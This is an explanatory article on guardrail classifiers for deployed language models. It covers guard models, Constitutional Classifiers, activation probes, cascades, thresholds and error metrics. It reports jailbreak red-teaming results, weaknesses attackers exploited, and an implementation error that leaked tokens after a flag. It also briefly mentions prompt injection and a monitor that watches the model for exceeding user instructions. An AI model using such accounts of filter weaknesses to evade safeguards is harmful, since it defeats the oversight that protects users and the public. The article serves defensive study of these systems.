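# Input and Output Guardrails for Deployed Language Models: How Filters Work, How Thresholds Are Set, and Why They Drift

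## What are input and output guardrails, and where do they sit?

Input and output guardrails are components that a company places around a deployed language model to check what goes in and what comes out. Each one compares a request or response with a policy, the written rules on which content to flag. The system can then block the text, send the request to another model, or only keep a record. Most current guardrails are classifiers, which are programs that score text by how likely it is to break the policy. A classifier that is itself a language model is called a guard model. The system acts when the score reaches a set value, called the threshold.

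Every such filter makes two kinds of error. Over-refusal means blocking requests that the policy allows, and under-blocking means letting through content that the policy forbids. Moving the threshold to reduce one usually increases the other.

### The path of one request

An input check scores the user's request, including content the user didn't type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users of its Claude Fable line, lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the things its classifiers examine. If someone attaches a document and asks a question about it, a sentence on page 40 can trigger a block that the user has no way of expecting.

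If the request passes, the main model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the application usually shows the text as it arrives, so the output check has to judge an unfinished answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a classifier at Anthropic that updates its score at every token and stops the stream once the score passes the threshold. This protection also depends on the code that stops the stream. The team had invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. One participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every test question, but the team traced the success to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens reach participants after the classifier had flagged the output.

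OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a longer chain. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower guard model sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk kinds. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the main model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it generates text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block or continue the answer.

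Developers who build on OpenAI's models can request moderation scores along with a response. If the response is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full output is ready, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. A developer who wants to act on the scores before users see the text has to hold the text back, which gives up the benefit of streaming.

The last stage runs after the answer has gone out. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. This slower review also covers harmful projects that message-by-message checks can miss because a user has split them into individually permissible steps and spread them over several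 sessions or accounts.

### Guardrails and trained refusals

Companies also train the main model to refuse. The model writes a trained refusal, such as "I can't help with that", the same way it writes anything else, while a guardrail's refusal comes from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, a response stopped by a classifier carries a machine-readable stop reason, so software can distinguish it from a refusal by Claude, which arrives as standard text. The server also reports the stopped response as a successful request, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not notice that a filter is blocking responses.

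The original argument for adding filters was that attackers could fairly easily get models to ignore their training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the system Sharma and colleagues built, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers around the model refused over 95%.

Trained refusals have become much stronger since. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 without its production filters, the model refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, against 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had picked attacks designed to beat earlier models, so Sol's figure doesn't show how it would perform on ordinary traffic. Even so, the gap is large enough to raise the question of what the filters still add.

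A second layer helps only to the extent that the two layers fail on different requests. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, "to decorrelate our safeguards". In a hypothetical system where each layer alone misses 5 attacks in 100, 1 attack in 400 gets past both if the misses are independent. If both layers miss the same attacks, 5 in 100 still get through. Real systems probably lie somewhere in between, because an attacker can keep searching for a prompt that beats both layers.

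Filters are also easier to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company spending several weeks rewriting the rules behind one classifier and retraining it while the main model stayed in service. A company can also set a filter differently for different customers, which is harder to do with behaviour trained into the model's weights. But filters require extra computation, 23.7% more than the unguarded model in Anthropic's 2025 system, and they block some harmless requests.

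### What filters have to catch

The filtered categories vary by company, but some are common. The strictest classifiers mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As models have grown more capable, these classifiers have also come to target cyber misuse, such as writing malware or working exploits. Both fields are hard to filter because much of the help is dual use, meaning that it can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, OpenAI's filter for general users restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, which vaccine researchers also need.

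OpenAI's moderation service divides self-harm into three categories: content that promotes or depicts it, statements of the speaker's intention to do it, and instructions for it. The service also has a category for sexual content involving minors, but this covers only text. OpenAI provides a separate image classifier to approved organisations. Many deployers also filter personal data, such as identity or card numbers, because disclosing it can cause harm. A simple pattern match is often enough to detect this data.

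With injected instructions, the user may be the victim. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and a model that reads them while working for someone else may follow them. A filter that scored only the user's own words would miss the planted text.

Some filters protect the company. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five policy areas for its classifiers, including help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI has begun to monitor the main model as a possible source of harm. One of Astra's monitors checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause the conversation.

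### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to refuse. According to Google's guidance for developers, most popular chatbots show a canned apology when a filter blocks content. A block in the middle of an answer leaves the user with a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those three areas because it measures few false alarms there. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity.

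Rewriting is gentler because the system removes or masks only the offending part, such as a card number, and lets the rest through. OpenAI gets a similar result another way. For accounts it rates as higher risk, it switches Astra to a more conservative setting, in which the model gives safe but less complete answers to a wider range of dual-use questions.

Fallback means sending the flagged request to a less capable model. On the Fable models, the user sees a notice and an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the message that set off the classifier is still part of the conversation. If users turn the automatic switch off, a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. People have disagreed about how visible fallback should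 be. Anthropic did not make it visible for AI-development requests until June 2026, after researchers complained, as its spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

A system can also ask for verification. OpenAI may prompt a flagged user to apply for a trusted access programme, and Anthropic runs similar schemes for security work and the life sciences. On a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under its standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders. Identity can also matter before anything is flagged, as Anthropic factors "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus 5 models.

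Logging alone doesn't affect the user immediately, but it may later lead to an account restriction, suspension or ban. Companies use logging to test a filter on live traffic before letting it block anything, a practice known as shadow deployment, and to collect cases for human review.

### Counting the errors

A small invented example fixes the terms. A filter checks 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful under the policy.

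| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are misses. The 999 harmless requests in the first column are false positives, and dividing them by all 99,900 harmless requests gives a false positive rate of 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

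So a filter that catches nine-tenths of the harm and wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred is still wrong about eleven times out of twelve when it fires. The cause is the base rate. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If the same filter guarded a service where 1% of requests were harmful, its precision would rise to about 48%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless at the original rate of 0.1%, because a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, while this one scores 99.0%.

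Companies often also publish the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the filter flags (1.09% in the table). A company can measure it on live traffic without judging which requests were truly harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer Anthropic system in shadow deployment. At most 50 in every 100,000 exchanges were therefore false positives, but the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

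### From word lists to guard models

The earliest filters were lists of forbidden words. They need little computation and are predictable, but they ignore context, so a list that blocks a threat also blocks a news report about the threat. OpenAI still named blocklists among its guardrails in October 2025, along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material.

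Machine-learned scoring reached a wide public in 2017, when Google released Perspective, a free service that rates how toxic a comment is. That June, The New York Times announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments, according to OODA Loop. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit behind it. Early versions gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned groups such as Muslims or gay people. Comments naming those groups were more often abusive in the training data, so the classifier had learned to associate the names themselves with toxicity.

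Perspective was built for comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all also used it to measure the toxicity of model output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

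In August 2022, OpenAI opened its Moderation endpoint, a web service that gave developers free checks for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team trained the classifiers behind it. Some kinds of harmful text are rare in real traffic, so a random sample contains few examples to learn from. The team therefore used active learning, in which the system helps choose which items people label next. The service now has thirteen categories and accepts images as well as text.

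These tools treated text the same way whether a user or an assistant had written it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that judging a prompt and judging a response are separate tasks, because users mostly request information and assistants mostly provide it. They also criticized the available tools for enforcing one fixed policy, running on small models, and giving developers no way to retrain them. Meta released their guard model with freely downloadable weights. They trained it on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and it covered six categories, from violence and hate to criminal planning. The policy is written in the guard model's prompt, so a deployer can replace it without retraining the model.

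The classifiers that now guard the most capable models cover a narrower range of content and are enforced much more strictly. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025, aimed at weapons-related content. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* that in April of that year OpenAI put a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical threats on its o3 and o4-mini models. Anthropic's first system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The response classifier had no access to the prompt, and attackers exploited this. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the problem with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then scores the response in batches, using the whole conversation as context.

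## How does a classifier turn a conversation into a decision?

A guard model takes a policy and a conversation as input and predicts whether the conversation breaks the policy. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "unsafe".

### From a conversation to a score

Llama Guard, the 2023 guard model from Inan and colleagues, takes an input with four parts. The first is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is a numbered list of categories, with a description of what each one forbids and allows. The third is the conversation. The fourth tells the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories on the second.

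The model processes this text like any other prompt. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In Llama Guard's vocabulary "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the model needs to generate only one token to give a score:

score = P("unsafe" | policy, conversation).

After training on this format, the model gives almost no probability to any other first token. The score then depends only on the gap between two logits:

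score = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe)).

Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.6 for "safe", which gives an "unsafe" score of about 0.20. A system with a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through, and one with a threshold of 0.15 blocks it. A deployer who uses only the model's most likely answer, here "safe", has in effect set the threshold at 0.5.

Some systems use only the classifier's written verdict. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that writes a short verdict, which a fixed program converts into a label and a list of risk categories. The system then either blocks the request or adds the guard's risk report in front of it and passes both to the main model. This design is easy to build, but it leaves the deployer no threshold to adjust.

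A guard also has to combine its categories into one decision. Older moderation services return a separate score for each category, and Inan and colleagues used the highest as the overall score. Llama Guard can also produce category scores if the deployer runs it once per category, with only that category in the policy. To make this work, the team randomly removed categories from the policy during training. If they removed every category that an example violated, they changed its label to "safe". This trained the model to judge text against the listed rules instead of a general idea of harm.

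### Fixed categories, a middle label and policies read at run time

Two guard models can classify the same prompt differently because their developers trained them on different policies. The Llama Guard line, WildGuard (2024, from the Allen Institute for AI) and ShieldGemma (2024, from Google) all classify text as safe or unsafe using categories their developers chose. The original Llama Guard is now of historical interest, and WildGuard and ShieldGemma serve mostly as baselines for newer models.

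The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, includes one such comparison. The table gives average F1 scores on seven English test sets for prompts and seven for responses. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. The last row is an average calculated from the team's individual scores.

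| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), better mode for each test set | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict mode throughout | 86.2 | 83.6 |

Llama Guard 4 scores lower than the smaller and older Llama Guard 3. Results like this may arise partly because each test set has its own policy. WildGuard scores 89.4 on prompts from the Aegis set but 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation set, where it flags too much.

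Qwen3Guard handles such disagreements by adding a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The deployer treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so the choice of mode works like a threshold with only two settings. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 on Aegis in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's set, it scores higher in loose mode, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.

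The choice of mode also accounts for much of Qwen3Guard's lead. Its headline average for prompts uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set, an option the other models did not have. With one mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, level with WildGuard. Its lead on responses barely changes when the mode is fixed.

The Qwen Team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a guard more permissive about borderline cases, and they used this effect to find controversial examples. They split their data in half and trained two kinds of model on one half, adjusting the mix of examples to make one kind strict and the other lenient. Both kinds then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two disagreed. They repeated the process with the halves swapped to cover all 1.19 million examples. The controversial examples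 are therefore those on which two versions of the same guard disagreed, which may not be the ones people would disagree about.

A classifier trained only on labelled examples has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, and changing the policy requires retraining. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, take the policy as an input and reason about it in writing before giving a verdict. Llama Guard also had the policy in its prompt, but it had to give its verdict in its first token. A developer can use gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning to look for the clause that led to a wrong verdict and reword it. OpenAI wrote *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) with ROOST, a group that works on open safety tools, to help developers word their policies and choose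 their length.

The written reasoning is not fully reliable as an explanation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy. In one test from the same report, a model had to label each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version. These scores are low partly because of the scoring rule. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score only 48%.

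On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, the two safeguard models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, reached F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9. Qwen3Guard, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 82.8 in loose mode. The comparison is rough because the tests used different policy wordings, but it fits OpenAI's caution that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a reasoning model. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. The main advantage of the safeguard models is that a developer can change a policy in minutes without new training data.

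### Training a classifier from written rules

For Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, people write the policy in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into the thousands of labelled examples needed to train the classifier. Sharma and colleagues published the whole procedure in January 2025, along with the rules for one of their classifiers.

The rules, called a constitution, list harmful and harmless categories. In the chemical weapons constitution, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals and getting around the controls on them. The harmless list is much longer. It includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines, as well as crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Those crimes are on the list to teach the classifier what falls outside its subject, and another safeguard has to catch them.

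A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, then writes requests for every category on both lists, and both harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals, which would mistrain the classifier. The team then augments the examples, making variants with the same meaning and label by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the surrounding instructions, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds ordinary harmless text from contractors.

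The team also had a model invent new attacks as training data for an early prototype. They left this step out of the later chemical weapons classifier because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the harmful categories and interfered with training.

The harmless list helps the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding the examples generated from it improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because the team limits how many harmless requests the system may block. A classifier that gives harmless text lower scores can stay within that limit at a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

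Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Models already trained to be harmless did worse as starting points, probably because they had learned a different definition of harm. For example, such a model might treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, when the constitution covers only explosives connected with chemical weapons.

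The input classifier scores a conversation much as Llama Guard does. A template describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation was harmful, and the score comes from how the classifier continues that sentence. The output classifier needs a different design because it has to judge answers while they are still being written.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Sharma and colleagues gave the output classifier a value head, a small added layer that converts the network's internal state into a single number. After each token, this number estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. In their tests, predicting a word was more accurate than using a value head for both prompts and responses, but they chose the value head because it made it simpler to check the streamed answer at every token.

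The difficulty in training is that the labels apply to whole answers. An answer that becomes dangerous in its fifth paragraph has the label "harmful" from its first word. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. It equals −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. The other term, L_NTP, keeps training the network to predict ordinary text, and λ sets that term's weight.

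There were two ways to define p_t. The classifier could use its current estimate, which makes training stable because every token supplies its own correction. Or it could use the highest estimate so far, which matches how the filter works in deployment, where one high score ends the answer for good. With the highest estimate, only one token at a time supplies a correction, and training can become unstable. The team blended them:

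p_t = (1 − ω) · (current estimate) + ω · (highest estimate so far),

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

For the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team tried to locate the token at which an answer becomes unsafe. They cut each unsafe answer off after every token and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate. Models sometimes produce harmful continuations from harmless beginnings, so another model also had to judge the text up to that point unsafe. The team then labeled every token from the first confirmed one onward as unsafe.

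A streaming guard, unlike one that checks complete texts, has more chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer as the answer gets longer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly fired on 1 token in 100,000, independently each time, it would interrupt about 2% of harmless 2,000-token answers. Streaming Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by acting only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because neighbouring tokens tend to receive similar scores.

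A stream check can also correctly flag harmful content only after the user has seen some of it. The Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the guard first fired within that sentence in about 86% of them. On 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked answers at the token where their classifier fired and checked what a user would already have seen. Out of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 had leaked harmful content before the block.

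Guards designed for complete texts can also check a stream, but only by rereading it from the beginning as it grows. A guard that checks a 1,024-token answer this way every 32 tokens processes 16,896 tokens in all, about 16 times the length of the answer. A streaming guard processes each token once, but streaming lowers Qwen3Guard's F1 by about two points on average.

### How the 2025 system performed

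Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions, and their results are easy to mix up. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team set it to be as hard to break as possible, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate was too high for any product offered to customers, but the prototype let the team test whether the approach could work at all.

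The team invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave, and none contained more than five answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

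The later version covered only chemical weapons and ran on smaller, cheaper classifiers. The team tested it against the 10,000 machine-written attacks described earlier. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The figure applies only to the chemical weapons policy. When the team used the improved method with the prototype's wider subject matter, the false positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%.

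Most of the false positives came from people asking about chemistry. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In real chatbot conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of requests in addition to the 3.6% that the main model refused by itself. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had not learned enough chemistry to distinguish advanced questions from dangerous ones.

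The 23.7% computing overhead is an estimate based on prices. The average conversation in the team's sample had about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The input classifier processed all of the input and the output classifier all of the output, so about 97% of the tokens they processed were input that the main model had already processed. A system with less overhead would have to avoid repeating that work.

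In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system in a week-long demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the demonstration. The conditions favoured attackers in some ways, since they got immediate automatic feedback when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, the result showed that people outside the company could break the improved system within a week.

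### Judging the response together with the prompt

The 2025 output classifier checked answers without the prompt, but some answers are harmful only in combination with it. An answer can look ordinary and still give dangerous instructions to someone who knows the prompt. Even a better output classifier could not solve this without the prompt as input.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their exchange classifier by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities that paid attackers found per thousand queries. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The rate fell from 0.019 with separate classifiers to 0.009 with the exchange classifier.

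Refusals also fell, from 0.073% of live traffic to 0.038%. Context evidently helps the classifier recognize harmless responses as well as harmful ones. But the exchange classifier has to process the conversation in addition to the response, and it required 50% more computing than the system it replaced.

### Probes

The main model has already done most of the work of interpreting the conversation by the time it writes a word. At each token, every layer of its network produces activations, which the system would normally discard. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

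z_t = w · h_t + b.

Here h_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, w contains the weights, and b is a constant. The result z_t is a logit, as in the guard models above, and the same function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts it to a probability.

Single tokens can set off a probe by accident, so the team averages the logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

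In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens. A brief spike has little effect on the average, but evidence that continues over many tokens pushes it up.

The probe faces the same training problem as the output classifier. Take two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. The labels for that paragraph contradict each other, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on text that is perfectly safe. The team's solution was to weight each token's penalty by how harmful the probe already considers it:

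L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ).

The denominator sums over all tokens s in the sequence, and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest logits. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the shared paragraph a low score without penalty, even in the answer that later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. This suits a streaming filter, because one false alarm stops everything that follows. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

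The probe needs very little computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks through, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to let it block anything by itself.

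Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The published experiments support only the more modest claim that a probe and a separate classifier are more likely to catch each other's misses than two separate classifiers are. On the attack data, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining a probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers.

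### The cascade

A cascade uses a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the cheap check finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share e of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + e · c₂.

If a small check uses 1 unit of compute, a large one uses 50, and the small check passes 5% of traffic to the large one, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units. Running the large check on everything would use 50 units, about 14 times as much.

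The first check, which uses little compute, can raise many false alarms because each one only sends the exchange to a closer check that uses more compute. If the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, of harmless traffic.

Recall multiplies in the same way, which lowers it, because a harmful exchange is blocked only if both checks catch it. If the first check, which uses less compute, catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 96% of those it receives, the system catches 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%. Even a perfect second check could not raise this above 95%, because it never receives the other 5%. Designers therefore set the first check's threshold low and accept more escalations.

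Anthropic's 2025 system instead let either classifier block an exchange by itself. If two classifiers each caught 90% of harmful exchanges and their misses were independent, together they would catch 99%, while a cascade of the same two would catch 81%. But letting either one block also combines their false alarms and requires running both on every exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two separate exchange classifiers, one small and one larger. In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

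z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

For example, if the probe's logit were 2 and the classifier's were −3, the combined logit would be 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a probability of about 0.44. A low classifier score can outweigh a high probe score, but the probe score still affects the decision. The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage monitor, by contrast, checks for sensitive topics rather than signs of an attack.

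In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the closer check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The closer check therefore cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe sent it. Under the earlier design, in which any flag led to a refusal, a probe with this threshold would have blocked more than one request in twenty.

### Which saving, and compared with what?

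The published figures for how much computing the newer system saves differ because they describe different versions of it. One version of the abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives a 5.4-fold reduction in computing and a refusal rate of 0.036% for the cascade of two separate classifiers, before the team added the probe. The version in the conference proceedings gives a 40-fold reduction and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system. Both reductions are relative to running the single exchange classifier on all traffic, and that classifier used more computing than the system it replaced.

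The next table sets the older system's added computation at 100. That system is the team's own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Added computing cost | Refusals on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
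| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final system therefore uses about 29 times less compute than the older system and about 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Escalation can't explain the whole 40-fold reduction. If the probe used no compute and the classifier behind it used as much as the baseline, passing on 5.5% of traffic would reduce compute about 18-fold. The rest probably comes from a classifier that needs less compute and from more efficient engineering. Anthropic also reports about 1% in added compute, but this is a share of the compute used to run the main model, here Claude Opus 4, so it is comparable to the 23.7% of 2025 and not to the other reductions.

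Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. It compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with a 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample and was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% rate of the team's own version of the older system, the drop is about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more often than the cascade without a probe, but the probe clearly reduced the compute needed.

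The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The resulting rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts is the lowest in the table, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate measured for the cascade without a probe, the same number of attempts would have found fewer than two vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not much evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. Even at the older system's rate, the expected number would have been only about four. The campaigns also differed in their rewards and some of their questions. The safer conclusion is that the final system is about as hard to break as the cascade without a probe, and perhaps harder, while using roughly an eighth of the compute.

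## How is the threshold chosen?

Every refusal rate in the last section depends on a threshold that someone chose. Raising the threshold on any of the Anthropic team's systems would have made it refuse less but miss more attacks.

### The choices a classifier offers

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, using a set of labelled requests. It runs from 0% on both rates, where the threshold is above every score and the filter flags nothing, to 100% on both, where the threshold is below every score and the filter flags everything. Choosing a threshold selects a point on this curve, but raising the curve requires a better classifier.

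*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured several such points for three classifiers that separate phishing and spam from legitimate email, a task with the same two kinds of error. The team trained BERT, a small language model, on 26,202 labelled emails, but only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to give a probability of phishing. The table gives recall on about 8,000 test emails at five settings, with the measured false positive rate in brackets.

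| Target false positive rate | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.0%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 0.5% | 99.2% (0.3%) | 72.9% (0.2%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 99.5% (0.6%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (5.2%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 88.7% (1.5%) |
| 10% | 100.0% (9.7%) | 97.0% (6.0%) | 95.3% (6.7%) |

BERT's curve rises steeply and then flattens. Raising the false positive rate from 0.6% to 5.2% produces about nine times as many false alarms and adds 0.4 percentage points of recall. BERT's near-perfect scores may partly reflect differences between the public collections the emails came from, because a simple program could identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time.

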